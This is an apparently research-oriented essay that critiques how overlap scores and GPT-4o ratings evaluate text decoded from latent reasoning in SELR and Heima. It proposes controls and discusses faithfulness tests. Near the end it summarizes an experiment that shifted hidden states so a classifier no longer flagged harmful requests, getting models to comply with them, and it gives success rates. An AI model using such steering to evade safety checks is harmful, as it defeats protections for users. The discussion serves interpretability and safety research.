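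Some preprocessing removes information that a reader needs. Post replaced rare words in both texts with one shared placeholder, a mistake he thinks researchers could easily make. This raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4 because different rare words now matched. If a program replaced numbers this way, 13 and 30 would become the same token, and the false copy of the ship sentence would score a perfect 1.

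A program can use smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers, so that one n-gram length with no matches doesn't set the whole score to zero. Exponential smoothing, the setting in Post's example command, replaces the first zero count with 1/2 and the next with 1/4. Add-one smoothing adds one to the numerator and denominator of the precision for every n-gram length above one. The same paraphrase scores about twice as high with add-one smoothing as with exponential smoothing.

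**Pooling or averaging.** Smoothing matters most when a researcher scores short texts one at a time. BLEU was designed for a whole test set, so the standard procedure adds up the matches and the totals from every text, then computes the four precisions and one brevity penalty. For a test set made up of the false copy and the true paraphrase, the pooled precisions are 16/26, 12/24, 10/22 and 9/20. The combined length is 26 words against 28 in the references, and BLEU-4 is 0.46. Scoring each text without smoothing and averaging the results gives 0.43. Zero counts are rare in a large pool, as Post points out, so one decoded text's zero count is unlikely to make the pooled score zero.

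A text can match more n-grams when it has more references. Post reports that the same English-to-Finnish system had a BLEU score of 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. For ROUGE, Lin compares the text with each reference separately and takes the highest score. Extra references could help with latent reasoning, where most problems have several valid solutions, but someone would have to write them. A second reference worded like the paraphrase would raise the paraphrase's score, but it would not lower the score of the copy with the wrong number.

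The DUC contests computed ROUGE-L with a very large β, which makes the score depend only on recall. This hardly affects the ship example, because the texts have similar lengths. It matters more when a decoder writes too much. If a decoded text repeats the 14-word reference exactly and then adds 14 irrelevant words, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. It scores 0.67 with β = 1, and 1 if only recall counts. A recall-only score therefore doesn't penalize a decoder for adding details that are not in the hidden state.

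Lin gives a second version of ROUGE-L for texts with several sentences. It finds the LCS of each reference sentence with every sentence of the decoded text, then counts each reference word that appears in at least one of these subsequences. For example, if one decoded sentence matches the first and second words of a five-word reference sentence, and another matches the first, third and fifth, then four of the five words count as matched.

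This version ignores the order of the decoded sentences, so shuffling the steps of a decoded solution doesn't change its score. A program that treats the whole passage as one sequence would usually give the shuffled solution a lower score. Sentence order may matter little in a summary, but an account of reasoning is wrong if it uses a result before deriving it.

The BLEU and ROUGE formulas give scores from 0 to 1, but many papers multiply them by 100. Zhao and colleagues do this, so a BLEU-4 score of 20 in their results is 0.20 in the formula above.

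Post's remedy is a program called SacreBLEU. It takes untokenized text, applies its own tokenization to the decoded text and the references, and prints a short line listing the settings, including case, number of references, smoothing, tokenization and software version. Another researcher can then reproduce the score or see why two scores aren't comparable. Zhao and colleagues do not state which package, tokenization or smoothing method they used for BLEU-4, or which weighting they used for ROUGE-L.

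### Agreement with human judgment

Researchers have justified word-overlap scores by their correlation with human grades. Lin tested 17 versions of ROUGE on summaries from the DUC contests of 2001 to 2003, which human judges had already graded. He computed each system's average ROUGE score and average human grade, then calculated the correlation between the two across systems, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

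ROUGE-L's correlation with the human grades varied by task. For 100-word summaries of single documents, it was 0.83 in 2001 and 0.99 in 2002, using one reference and unaltered words. For summaries of about 10 words, it was 0.97. For 100-word summaries of several documents, it was only 0.49 to 0.65, depending on the year and the number of references. Lin suggests that small samples may explain the weaker results, since judges graded only about 30 summaries per system for most multi-document tasks, compared with 149 or more for single documents.

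Even the high correlations don't transfer easily to decoded hidden states. They compare averages over many summaries, so errors in scoring individual summaries can cancel out. The 2001 single-document figure, for instance, came from 12 systems with 149 summaries each. Such a result supports using ROUGE-L to rank systems on that task. It gives much less reason to trust the score of a single decoded passage, which has to be right if someone wants to learn from it what a model was doing in a particular case.

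The human judges also graded only content coverage. They compared each system's summary with one written by a person and estimated how much of the human-written summary's content it covered. A perfect correlation with their grades would show that ROUGE-L measures this coverage well, but not that the summaries were accurate or useful.

Reiter (2022), in *Why is ROUGE so popular*, writes that he knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice. It predicted usefulness poorly in a student project he describes, and he says the few earlier studies did not find good correlations either. He contrasts such scores with task-based tests, such as having doctors correct computer-written summaries of their consultations before releasing them. A researcher could test decoded reasoning similarly, for example by checking whether it helps people predict what the model will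 do when a number in the problem changes.

Post attributes BLEU's wide adoption partly to its "reasonable correlation with human judgments" in machine translation, but adds that it has many weaknesses and that translation researchers used it together with larger manual evaluations. Translation suits such a score because the source sentence determines what a good translation must mean, and a skilled bilingual reader can check it, whereas nobody can read a hidden state to check a decoded passage. Zhao and colleagues don't compare their overlap scores with human grades of the decoded passages, so their results don't show how well the scores would agree with a careful reader, even about how similar two texts are.

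### METEOR, BERTScore and a rating by GPT-4o

Zhao and colleagues also use three measures that depend less on exact wording. In the ship example, a better measure would have to score the true paraphrase higher and the false copy lower, and raising the paraphrase's score is much easier.

METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie introduced in 2005, pairs up individual words in the two texts. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "sailing" and "sails", and then synonyms from a dictionary called WordNet. From the number of pairs it computes a precision P and a recall R, which the original version combines with much more weight on recall. It then subtracts a penalty if the matching words are scattered:

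METEOR = [10 P R / (R + 9 P)] × [1 − 0.5 × (chunks / pairs)³]

A chunk is an unbroken run of paired words that appear in the same order in both texts. WordNet lists "3" as a synonym of "three" and does the same for 10 and 30, so METEOR can pair seven words of the paraphrase with the reference, in three chunks. The paraphrase therefore scores about 0.49, which corrects much of the underscoring by BLEU-4 (0) and ROUGE-L (0.23). METEOR still scores the false copy far too high, at 0.93, because 13 of its 14 words are paired.

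BERTScore (Zhang et al., 2020) compares hidden states from a separate language model instead of matching words. It runs both texts through that model to get a vector for each token. For each token in the decoded text, it then finds the reference token with the most similar vector. Precision is the average of these similarities. To get recall, BERTScore does the same for each token in the reference, comparing it with the decoded text. It usually combines the two with equal weight.

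Since a vector depends on meaning and context as well as spelling, "thirty" can match "30" closely, and "takes her" can get partial credit against "covers". BERTScore should therefore penalize the paraphrase less than BLEU-4 does, but it is also unlikely to penalize the false copy much. The numbers 13 and 30 have similar uses and appear here between the same words, so their vectors are probably similar. Even if that token did not match at all, its score would be averaged with those of 13 other tokens that match almost perfectly.

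The remaining measure is a rating from 1 to 5 by OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues copied the instructions from Heima. GPT-4o receives the picture, the question, the decoded passage and the reference, which is labeled the ground truth in the instructions. It rates how close the decoded passage is to the reference and gives a reason. A rating of 1 means the two are unrelated, and 5 means they differ only negligibly in phrasing.

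GPT-4o could correct both mistakes, because it can recognize that "ten miles per hour" means 10 mph and that 13 is the wrong distance. It is less clear whether its rating would reflect the wrong distance. Under the instructions, a passage gets a 3 if it shares the main elements but contains "significant factual errors", and a 4 if it has minor differences in phrasing, focus or specific details. One wrong number in an otherwise perfect copy fits either description. A 3, the lowest rating the instructions clearly support for the false copy, is still in the middle of the scale.

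The instructions also tell GPT-4o to grade similarity to the reference, even though it has the picture and the question and could sometimes use them to check the passage without the reference. The rating, like the overlap scores, can therefore be low for an accurate account of a solution that differs from the reference.

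## The published scores and the controls they need

SELR's image version and Heima both train on LLaVA-CoT-100k, a dataset of about 100,000 questions about pictures, each with a written summary, caption and reasoning passage. Zhao and colleagues set aside 5% of it for testing, retrained SELR on the rest, and measured how closely the decoded passages matched the ones in the dataset. They report that SELR scored higher than Heima on summaries and captions and about the same on reasoning. They don't report what a decoder would score without the right hidden state, so their results don't show how much of each score depends on that state.

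### SELR against Heima

In the table below, BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and BERTScore run from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o's ratings run from 1 to 5. The last three rows compare whole solutions. One-stage SELR decodes the whole solution at once, while for the two-stage versions Zhao and colleagues joined the three decoded passages.

| Passage | System | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
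| Summary | Heima | 15.9 | 41.6 | 73.4 | 4.1 |
| Summary | SELR, two-stage, exponential | 19.00 | 43.72 | 76.78 | 4.24 |
| Summary | SELR, two-stage, uniform | 19.95 | 44.60 | 77.19 | 4.30 |
| Caption | Heima | 12.8 | 37.9 | 71.4 | 2.7 |
| Caption | SELR, two-stage, exponential | 18.31 | 42.74 | 75.04 | 3.26 |
| Caption | SELR, two-stage, uniform | 18.42 | 43.01 | 75.09 | 3.27 |
| Reasoning | Heima | 11.2 | 32.7 | 66.6 | 3.2 |
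| Reasoning | SELR, two-stage, exponential | 11.37 | 32.08 | 66.83 | 3.42 |
| Reasoning | SELR, two-stage, uniform | 10.86 | 31.59 | 66.54 | 3.38 |
| Whole solution | SELR, one-stage | 19.72 | 38.04 | 70.01 | 3.25 |
| Whole solution | SELR, two-stage, exponential | 20.10 | 38.32 | 69.92 | 3.46 |
| Whole solution | SELR, two-stage, uniform | 20.07 | 38.37 | 69.86 | 3.44 |

SELR outperforms Heima on summaries and captions but not consistently on reasoning passages, although Zhao and colleagues write that it consistently does so on all three. With uniform sampling, SELR's captions score 5.6 points higher than Heima's on BLEU-4 and 5.1 higher on ROUGE-L. On the reasoning passage, Heima beats both versions of SELR on ROUGE-L and the uniform version on BLEU-4 and BERTScore. The exponential version leads Heima on BLEU-4 by only 0.17 points. SELR does better on the GPT-4o rating and on METEOR (34.3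 and 33.6, against 32.7 for Heima), so the two systems are roughly tied on reasoning.

The reasoning passage matters most for understanding how the model reached its answer, but it scores lowest on every measure except the GPT-4o rating.

GPT-4o gave its lowest ratings to both systems' captions, even though SELR's captions score about seven points higher on BLEU-4 than its reasoning passages. This may be because captions share much of their standard wording with the reference but get objects or colors wrong, while a reasoning passage can make the same argument in different words. Shen and colleagues treat Heima's higher rating for reasoning as evidence of its "robustness and versatility". But Heima's decoders receive the question, and it is easier to make up plausible reasoning from a question than to guess what a picture looks like.

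In the whole-solution rows for the two-stage versions, BLEU-4 rises to about 20, higher than for any of the three passages scored separately, even though joining the passages adds no new text. The other measures fall between the separate scores, as expected. At least two explanations are possible. If Zhao and colleagues scored texts one at a time without smoothing, a passage with no matching four-word sequence would get zero on its own but not as part of a longer text. Joining also lets words in the decoded caption match words in the reference reasoning. Either way, the whole-solution score of 20 is not evidence that SELR recovers the reasoning better than its score of 11 suggests.

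Zhao and colleagues also use the whole-solution rows to argue that decoding one step at a time works better than decoding everything at once. The difference is less than half a point on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, and BERTScore is slightly higher for decoding everything at once. The GPT-4o ratings support their conclusion more clearly, at 3.44 and 3.46 for step-by-step decoding and 3.25 for decoding all at once.

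### Where Heima's scores come from

Heima's decoding scores almost certainly come from Shen and colleagues' 2025 paper, not from the smaller version that Zhao and colleagues retrained. All 15 scores, including METEOR and the GPT-4o ratings, match those in the 2025 paper to the last digit. A retrained system tested on different examples would be very unlikely to reproduce them all. Zhao and colleagues don't mention taking the numbers from the earlier paper.

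Heima and SELR differ in much more than their method of decoding. Heima's hidden states come from an 11-billion-parameter model and SELR's from one with 3 billion. Shen and colleagues tested Heima's decoders on 4,300 examples from their own split of the dataset, while SELR's test set has about 5,000. The two groups may also have used different tokenization, smoothing or versions of GPT-4o.

Heima may also have had an advantage because it starts from LLaVA-CoT, which its developers had already trained on this dataset. Shen and colleagues kept the test examples away from the decoders, but the model that produced the hidden states had probably seen them, and its states for familiar examples might be easier to decode. SELR starts from a general-purpose Qwen model, which Zhao and colleagues retrained without the test examples.

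With test sets this large, chance is unlikely to explain Heima's one-point lead over the uniform version in ROUGE-L on reasoning. For example, if individual passage scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 5,000 passages would have a standard error of 0.14 points. But a different test set or tokenizer could easily move a score by a point. A fair comparison would use the same test examples and scoring program for both systems.

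### What a decoder can score without the hidden state

Passages about unrelated pictures can share a lot of wording if they come from the same writer. GPT-4o wrote the passages in this dataset, according to *LLaVA-CoT*, a blog post from the data company Oxen.ai that also shows a prompt requiring a fixed format. A model trained on this dataset learns the same patterns. Zhao and colleagues print the LLaVA-CoT model's answers to questions about a table of survey results and a map of Maryland. In both answers, the summary includes the words "I will analyze the" and the caption begins with "The image".

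An invented example shows how much such phrases can contribute. Suppose the reference caption is:

"the image shows a black car parked on a city street in front of a brick building"

A decoder produces one caption from the right hidden state and another from the state for a different picture:

| Hidden state | Decoded caption | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right picture | the image shows a black car on a city street in front of a building | 71.3 | 93.8 |
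| Different picture | the image shows a white dog lying on a wooden floor in front of a sofa | 31.6 | 60.6 |

The second caption describes the whole picture incorrectly, but it scores higher on both measures than any passage in the published results. Ten of its 16 words match, all in stock phrases such as "the image shows a" and "in front of a". The example exaggerates the effect because it is short and has little detail. In a real caption of several sentences, a smaller share of the words would probably match by accident.

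Summaries also have the advantage of mostly repeating the question. In their instructions to GPT-4o, both groups define a summary as "a brief restatement or paraphrasing of the question". For the map of Maryland, the question was whether Kent County lies north of Cecil County. LLaVA-CoT's summary describes a plan to study the map's layout and compare the two counties' positions. The model's reasoning then reverses those positions, but a decoder could reproduce the summary perfectly without any information about where the counties are. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders do best on summaries mainly because summaries depend on the question.

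SELR's decoder has to recover the question from the latent thought, so its high score for summaries is probably evidence that the hidden states carry information specific to each example. But recovering the question is not evidence that the latent thought contains reasoning.

Heima's decoders do receive the question, which helps them with captions and reasoning too. One question in Zhao and colleagues' examples asks what is to the left of the laptop on the right desk. A decoder can tell from those words alone that the picture contains a laptop and more than one desk, and it can guess that the setting is an office. It could then write a caption about an office with desks and a laptop that would match part of the reference even if the hidden state contained no information.

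Splitting a single dataset into training and test sets can also make decoding look easier than it would be in practice. LLaVA-CoT-100k draws on several older collections of questions about pictures. If a picture comes with more than one question, some could be in the training set and others in the test set, and the decoder could reuse a caption it had already learned. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the questions about a picture in the same set.

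### Four controls

The most direct control for Heima is a set of decoders trained on the same passages and prompt, but without the hidden state. Their score would show how much a language model can recover from the question and its knowledge of the dataset. Researchers should train these decoders without the hidden state from the start, rather than delete it from an existing decoder's input. A decoder trained with the hidden state may write badly without it, which would make the state look more useful than it is.

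This control would also test Shen and colleagues' conclusion, in the 2026 version of Heima's paper, that the compression loses very little information. A question-only decoder would have to be added to SELR, but it would still help measure how much of each passage follows from the question alone.

In a mismatched-state control, the researcher gives the unchanged trained decoder a hidden state from a different example and scores its output against the original reference. If the score hardly falls, the correct hidden state was contributing very little to it.

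For Heima, this control would require running the decoders again with the same question in the prompt but a different hidden state. For SELR, it would take almost no work. SELR's decoder receives nothing specific to an example except the latent thoughts, so Zhao and colleagues could pair each passage they have already decoded with the reference for a different example and recompute the scores.

The choice of the mismatched example also affects the result. If a researcher picks one at random, a picture of a car may get the hidden state for a dog or a bar chart, so the correct state would do better than the control even if it held only the general subject of the picture. A state from an example with the same question but a different picture is harder to beat. It also prevents SELR from getting credit for recovering the question, because both states would contain it.

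Another option is to give the decoder the average of the hidden states at the same position across many training examples. The average keeps what the states have in common, such as a signal that the passage should be a caption, and removes most of what is specific to one picture, so the score would mostly reflect stock phrasing. However, the average may not resemble any real hidden state. For instance, averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, and the decoder might respond to it with nonsense. The control would then score too low, which would exaggerate how much the right state contributes.

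These three controls estimate how low a score can go. A researcher also needs to know how high it can reasonably go, because two accurate descriptions of the same picture rarely use the same words. One way to find out is to have two people independently write the passages for a few hundred test examples and score one person's text against the other's.

A second set of passages written by GPT-4o, for the same pictures and questions, would give a fairer ceiling for SELR's and Heima's scores than passages by two human writers. Both systems learn GPT-4o's style from tens of thousands of passages, so they might match a GPT-4o reference more closely than a person would.

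Zhao and colleagues report none of these four controls, and neither does the main text of Shen and colleagues' 2025 paper. Papernotes' unofficial summary of the 2026 version lists none of them among the paper's experiments.

### A swapped-message test from Interlat

The mismatched-state control has a precedent in research on communication between models. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system in which one model sends another its hidden states instead of a written message. The sender writes a plan for a household task in Alfworld, a simulated environment. A small adapter passes the last-layer hidden states from that plan to the receiver, which has 20 steps to complete the task.

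Du and colleagues tested whether the receiver was using the content of the message by replacing the message with one from a different task. They also tested the receiver with no message. The table gives the percentage of tasks the receiver completed, averaged over three runs. The last two columns subtract each control's score from the score with the right message.

| Receiver and tasks | Right message | Swapped message | No message | Gain over swapped | Gain over none |
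|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, seen | 70.48 | 61.43 | 62.14 | 9.05 | 8.34 |
| Qwen 7B, unseen | 65.42 | 61.94 | 62.19 | 3.48 | 3.23 |
| Qwen 0.5B, seen | 61.19 | 53.57 | 50.48 | 7.62 | 10.71 |
| Qwen 0.5B, unseen | 57.46 | 47.01 | 44.03 | 10.45 | 13.43 |
| Llama 8B, seen | 70.71 | 65.00 | 63.57 | 5.71 | 7.14 |
| Llama 8B, unseen | 70.90 | 63.43 | 58.40 | 7.47 | 12.50 |

The right message beats the swapped one in every row, which is good evidence that the receiver uses something specific to the task. Comparing the right message only with no message would overstate how much its content helps. With Llama on unseen tasks, the right message adds 12.5 points over no message, but a message about the wrong task adds 5, so about 40% of the gain doesn't depend on what the message is about. Comparing SELR or Heima only with a decoder that has no hidden state could overstate the hidden state's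 contribution in the same way.

Du and colleagues' other tests show how much the choice of control matters. In one, they replaced the message with random vectors that had the same covariance as real hidden states but a mean of zero. The smaller Qwen receiver then completed only about 13% of unseen tasks, compared with 44% when it received no message. Against that control, the right message would seem to add 44 percentage points, mostly because the random vectors disrupted the receiver. An average state could disrupt a text decoder in the same way, so a researcher should check that the decoder still writes normal passages when it receives one.

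Random vectors that also kept the mean did much better with the larger Qwen receiver. It completed 64.93% of unseen tasks with them, half a percentage point less than with the real message. The evidence that the receiver used the details of the message is therefore much weaker in this case than in the others. The real message could still have been useful, because its mean may carry information about the task.

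In Interlat, Du and colleagues trained the receiver to produce different outputs for right and swapped messages, because otherwise it might have learned to ignore the messages. They report that it did not distinguish between the two for roughly the first 2,200 training steps. This training may have made the receiver react badly to swapped messages, which would increase the measured gain. SELR and Heima don't include swapped states in their training objectives, so a mismatched-state control would not have this problem for either of them.

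### Computing the gain

The same subtraction works for text scores. Let hᵢ be the hidden state for example *i*, Rᵢ its reference text, and hⱼ the state from another example. If *s* is a score such as ROUGE-L, the gain over *N* test examples is:

gain = (1/N) × Σ [ s(text decoded from hᵢ, Rᵢ) − s(text decoded from hⱼ, Rᵢ) ]

For the car caption, the gain in ROUGE-L is about 33 points, and the caption would score the other 61 points even with the wrong picture's hidden state. For BLEU-4, a researcher would subtract the pooled score with mismatched states from the pooled score with the right states. To estimate the uncertainty, they could draw a new test set at random from the existing examples, allowing repeats, and recompute the gain, perhaps 1,000 times. Repeating the calculation with different mismatched examples would show whether the result depends on the pairing.

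A ceiling makes the gain easier to interpret:

share of the possible gain = (score − control) / (ceiling − control)

SELR's ROUGE-L score for reasoning, with uniform sampling, is 31.59. Suppose two independent references scored 40 against each other. SELR would then achieve 47% of the possible gain over text decoded from mismatched states if that text scored 24, but only 16% if it scored 30. Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with either case. The same calculation would help with BERTScore and GPT-4o's ratings, because unrelated passages usually get a BERTScore well above zero and the ratings start at 1.

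Controls could also change how the systems compare. If a researcher swapped in the hidden state from another example, Heima's decoders would still have the original question and could write a reasonable summary, while SELR's decoder would describe the other example. Suppose that with these mismatched states, Heima scored 38 on ROUGE-L and SELR scored 25. The right hidden state would then add 3.6 points for Heima and 19.6 for SELR, although their published scores are only 3 points apart. Much of SELR's gain could come from recovering the question, so a fair comparison would also need mismatched examples that share the same question.

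Some decoded texts can be tested without a reference because they have a practical use. *LatentRAG* (Zheng and Worring, 2026) describes a model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The model computes hidden states instead of writing out thoughts and search queries, and a retrieval model uses the query states to find documents. A decoder can then turn the thought and query states into text from those states alone.

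Zheng and Worring train the hidden queries to rank documents in nearly the same way as written queries. A researcher could therefore run a decoded query through an ordinary search and count how many documents both it and the hidden query find. A correct paraphrase would do well even if it shared few words with the original query, while a query with the wrong name would probably do badly. As a mismatched-state control, the researcher could repeat the test with a query decoded from a different question, which would show how many documents match by chance.

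## Whether the decoded reasoning is the reasoning the model used

Even if a mismatched-state control showed that SELR's decoded text resembles its reference because of the right latent thoughts rather than stock phrasing, this wouldn't establish that the text describes how the model reached its answer. That conclusion also assumes that the model reasons the way the reference does and that it used the information the decoder found, and BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L scores support neither assumption.

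GPT-4o wrote the reference passages for SELR's picture training, and GPT-4 generated the arithmetic problems, so a high overlap score means that SELR's decoder explains a problem much as a GPT model would. Training may well have taught SELR to reason similarly, since its latent thoughts had to encode the reference solutions. But SELR could get the same score if it stored those solutions in its latent thoughts and reached its answers in another way.

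The decoder may also have worked out the steps itself from latent thoughts that hold only the problem. In Carmen's case, the numbers 10, 5, 3 and 8 and the fact that the question asks for a total time would be enough. If the latent thoughts also held the answer, working out the steps would be even easier.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds a related weakness in tests of models that describe another model's hidden states. On some tasks, the hidden states added nothing to what the describing model could get from the original input text, so success on those tasks is not evidence that a description reveals anything about the other model's internal processing. SELR's decoder doesn't receive the input text, but it has the same problem if the latent thoughts contain a copy of the question.

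### A correct solution and a wrong answer

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which SELR's decoded reasoning and its answer disagree. In the problem, Tom's ship travels at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the model has to find how long the return takes. The decoded text is 4−1=3, 3*10=30, 30/6=5. These steps are correct and give 5 hours, but the model's answer is 2.

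They conclude that the decoded text is not the model's true reasoning path. It can't be a complete account, because nothing in those three steps leads to 2. Some of it could still be accurate. The model may have worked out the 30 miles and then made a mistake in the division, in which case only the last decoded step is wrong. Or the latent thoughts may have held all three steps while the model got its answer directly from the question. Or they may have held only the numbers in the question, and the decoder solved the problem itself.

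Another possibility is that a decoder that has learned to write correct solutions might pick out a correct solution from the latent thoughts and miss the incorrect one that produced the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the latent thoughts of Coconut and CODI models on problems the models had answered incorrectly, and found at least one valid solution 24% to 36% of the time. In these cases, the latent thoughts encoded an incorrect solution more strongly.

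SELR's training encourages this kind of error because it teaches the decoder to write the dataset's solution even when the model answers the problem incorrectly. No training example has a description of a mistake as its target output, so there is little reason to expect the decoder to report one.

Zhao and colleagues say such disagreements can happen "occasionally" but don't give a count. They could get one by comparing the last number in each decoded solution with the model's answer and with the correct answer. SELR gets more than half of GSM8K wrong, so there would be many cases to examine. Correct answers are less informative because if the model had answered 5, its answer would have agreed with the decoded text whether or not the decoder had solved the problem on its own.

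### The consistency score

To test whether the decoded text reflects the model's reasoning, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 1 how well the text agrees with the model's final answer. They used their test questions from LLaVA-CoT-100k and separated the questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| System | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
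| SELR, one-stage | 0.448 | 0.491 | 0.262 |
| SELR, two-stage, uniform | 0.468 | 0.512 | 0.272 |
| SELR, two-stage, exponential | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.240 |

They argue that the score gap between correct and incorrect answers suggests the decoded text contains genuine reasoning rather than generic text added afterwards. The gap is some evidence against completely generic text, which should score about the same whether the answer is right or wrong, but it is not evidence that the text describes the model's reasoning.

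Imagine a decoder that always states the correct solution, regardless of what the model did. Its text would agree with the model's correct answers and disagree with the incorrect ones. A decoder that accurately reported the model's reasoning, mistakes included, would agree with both. With a perfect rater, and a model whose answers always follow from its reasoning, the scores would be:

| What the decoder writes | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
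|---|---|---|
| The model's actual reasoning | 1 | 1 |
| The correct solution in every case | 1 | 0 |

We would therefore expect a gap like SELR's from a decoder that tends to write correct solutions, but an accurate decoder could also produce one. The model might reason well and then make a mistake when writing its answer, or its latent thoughts might be harder to decode on difficult questions. Still, a larger gap should not count in a system's favor. Zhao and colleagues consider the exponential version the most faithful because it has the highest overall score, but it also has the lowest score on incorrect answers.

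The overall score is a poor guide because it mostly reflects questions the model answered correctly. The averages in the table imply that each version of SELR answered about 81% or 82% of these questions correctly. A system could raise its overall score by answering more questions correctly, even if its decoder got no better at reporting mistakes.

This also affects the comparison with Heima. On MathVista, one-stage SELR scored 0.210 for consistency and Heima scored 0.167. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 25.5% relative improvement and attribute it to using one model for both reasoning and decoding. But SELR also answered more questions correctly, 65.1% compared with 59.9% for their retrained Heima. If the gap in consistency between correct and incorrect answers were as large on MathVista as in the table above, the difference in accuracy would account for about 0.012 of the 0.043 difference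 in consistency.

Both scores are low, which is more striking than the difference between them. SELR's average on MathVista, across right and wrong answers, is lower than the 0.262 that the same version scored on wrong answers alone in the other test. The decoded text seems to have had little to do with the answer on most MathVista questions.

A better use of the same ratings would be to have GPT-4o compare the decoded text with both the model's answer and the correct one, using only questions the model got wrong. If the text agreed better with the correct answer, the decoder would probably be supplying a solution the model had not followed.

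Zhao and colleagues are more careful when discussing limitations, where they write that "self-explainable" should mean "self-decodable latents with meaningful faithfulness signals", not a guarantee that the reasoning is fully transparent. They call the consistency score a first step and note that written reasoning is often unfaithful too. They also argue that the usual faithfulness tests, which alter the prompt or the written steps, have no direct counterpart for latent thoughts. That is too pessimistic, since researchers have altered both the prompts and the latent thoughts of latent-reasoning models.

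### Changing the question

It makes sense to check whether a model needs its latent thoughts before asking whether a decoded text describes them correctly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this by ending the latent reasoning early. Their models normally produce six latent thoughts, so they inserted the closing marker after zero to five and compared each resulting answer with the answer after all six.

On two sets of logic puzzles, ProsQA and the similar PrOntoQA, the latent-reasoning models almost always gave the same answer without any latent thoughts. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it before their answers settled. On GSM8K, every latent-reasoning model needed at least some of its latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore looked for solutions only in the arithmetic models, and they recommend that other researchers check whether a model's answers depend on its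 latent thoughts before interpreting them.

They also trained models to answer in any of three ways (immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning), so all three modes had the same training data. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning was at most 0.3 percentage points more accurate than answering immediately. On arithmetic, it was more accurate by 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2 and by 0.9 for Coconut on Llama, but slightly less accurate for the other two combinations of method and model. So an arithmetic model may rely on its latent thoughts when it uses them, yet be able to learn to do about as well without them.

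The 65% to 93% success rate of their search for valid solutions therefore applies only to arithmetic, where the latent thoughts matter. Unlike SELR's overlap scores, this rate comes with an estimate of the success rate expected by chance. When the search used solutions of the same length from other problems, it succeeded only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five tries per problem.

A second method needs no reference solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in the vocabulary projection of a latent thought and lists the calculations that could have produced it. If the number is 40 in Carmen's problem, the calculation could be 5 × 8, using two numbers from the question, or 30 + 10, using an earlier result and her time per crossword. To choose between them, a researcher can change one number in the question and run the model again. If there are 9 sudokus instead of 8, the highest-ranked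 number should change to 45 under the first calculation and stay at 40 under the second.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe made three such changes for each candidate step. They accepted a solution only if every step passed and the steps led to the model's answer. They ran this test on 460 problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found such a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of its three checks, 84% when it had to pass at least two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The figures for Coconut on Llama were up to 49 percentage points lower.

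The method also worked much less often on incorrect answers than on correct ones, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a model may skip steps when it gets a problem wrong, and they see readability as a possible sign that an answer is correct. The method is therefore less useful for understanding a model's mistakes.

These checks are much stronger evidence than resemblance to a reference, because they show that a latent thought tracks a particular calculation. But they don't show that the answer depends on that thought. Changing 8 sudokus to 9 in the question changes the input to everything the model computes. The latent thought could go from 40 to 45, and the answer from 70 to 75, even if the model worked out the answer directly from the question, without using the latent thought.

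### Disturbing the latent thoughts

Another approach is to disturb the latent thoughts while keeping the question the same. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason with Coconut, using five latent thoughts, and compared this with written chain of thought. In one experiment, they swapped the latent thoughts or the written reasoning between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

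| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after swap (%) | Latent thoughts: accuracy before and after swap (%) | Answers changed, written (%) | Answers changed, latent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8, 43.4 | 60.9, 61.0 | 52.8 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2, 25.3 | 39.7, 40.6 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2, 37.3 | 71.3, 69.9 | 62.3 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5, 23.7 | 74.4, 71.0 | 74.9 | 23.1 |

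The models did much worse with the wrong written reasoning. The wrong latent thoughts changed 8% to 23% of individual answers but hardly affected accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent thoughts are "uninterpretable placeholders" and that the model reasons elsewhere.

This is convincing for the models they tested on MMLU, but their conclusion is too general. They had trained the models on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent thoughts are almost never necessary. That training did little to teach the models to use latent thoughts, and even less to teach them to do so on an exam about law or biology. In arithmetic, Coconut's accuracy collapsed when Aswal and colleagues deleted its latent thoughts, so they were more than placeholders there. The comparison with written reasoning may also exaggerate the difference, since a passage written for another question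 may name an answer that the model copies.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the models to comply with harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful requests from the models' hidden states, then shifted those states just enough that the classifier no longer recognized the requests as harmful. Shifting the states for written reasoning succeeded 50% of the time with Llama 3 and 58% with Llama 2. Shifting the latent thoughts succeeded 5% of the time with Llama 3 and 0% with Llama 2. With Qwen, the rates were much closer, at 11.9% for written reasoning and 9.6% for latent thoughts.

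This tests whether the models rely on their latent thoughts to tell that a request is harmful. They may not need to, because the request is still in the input. The result is weak evidence about whether a latent thought that contains an intermediate step affects the answer to a problem that requires that step.

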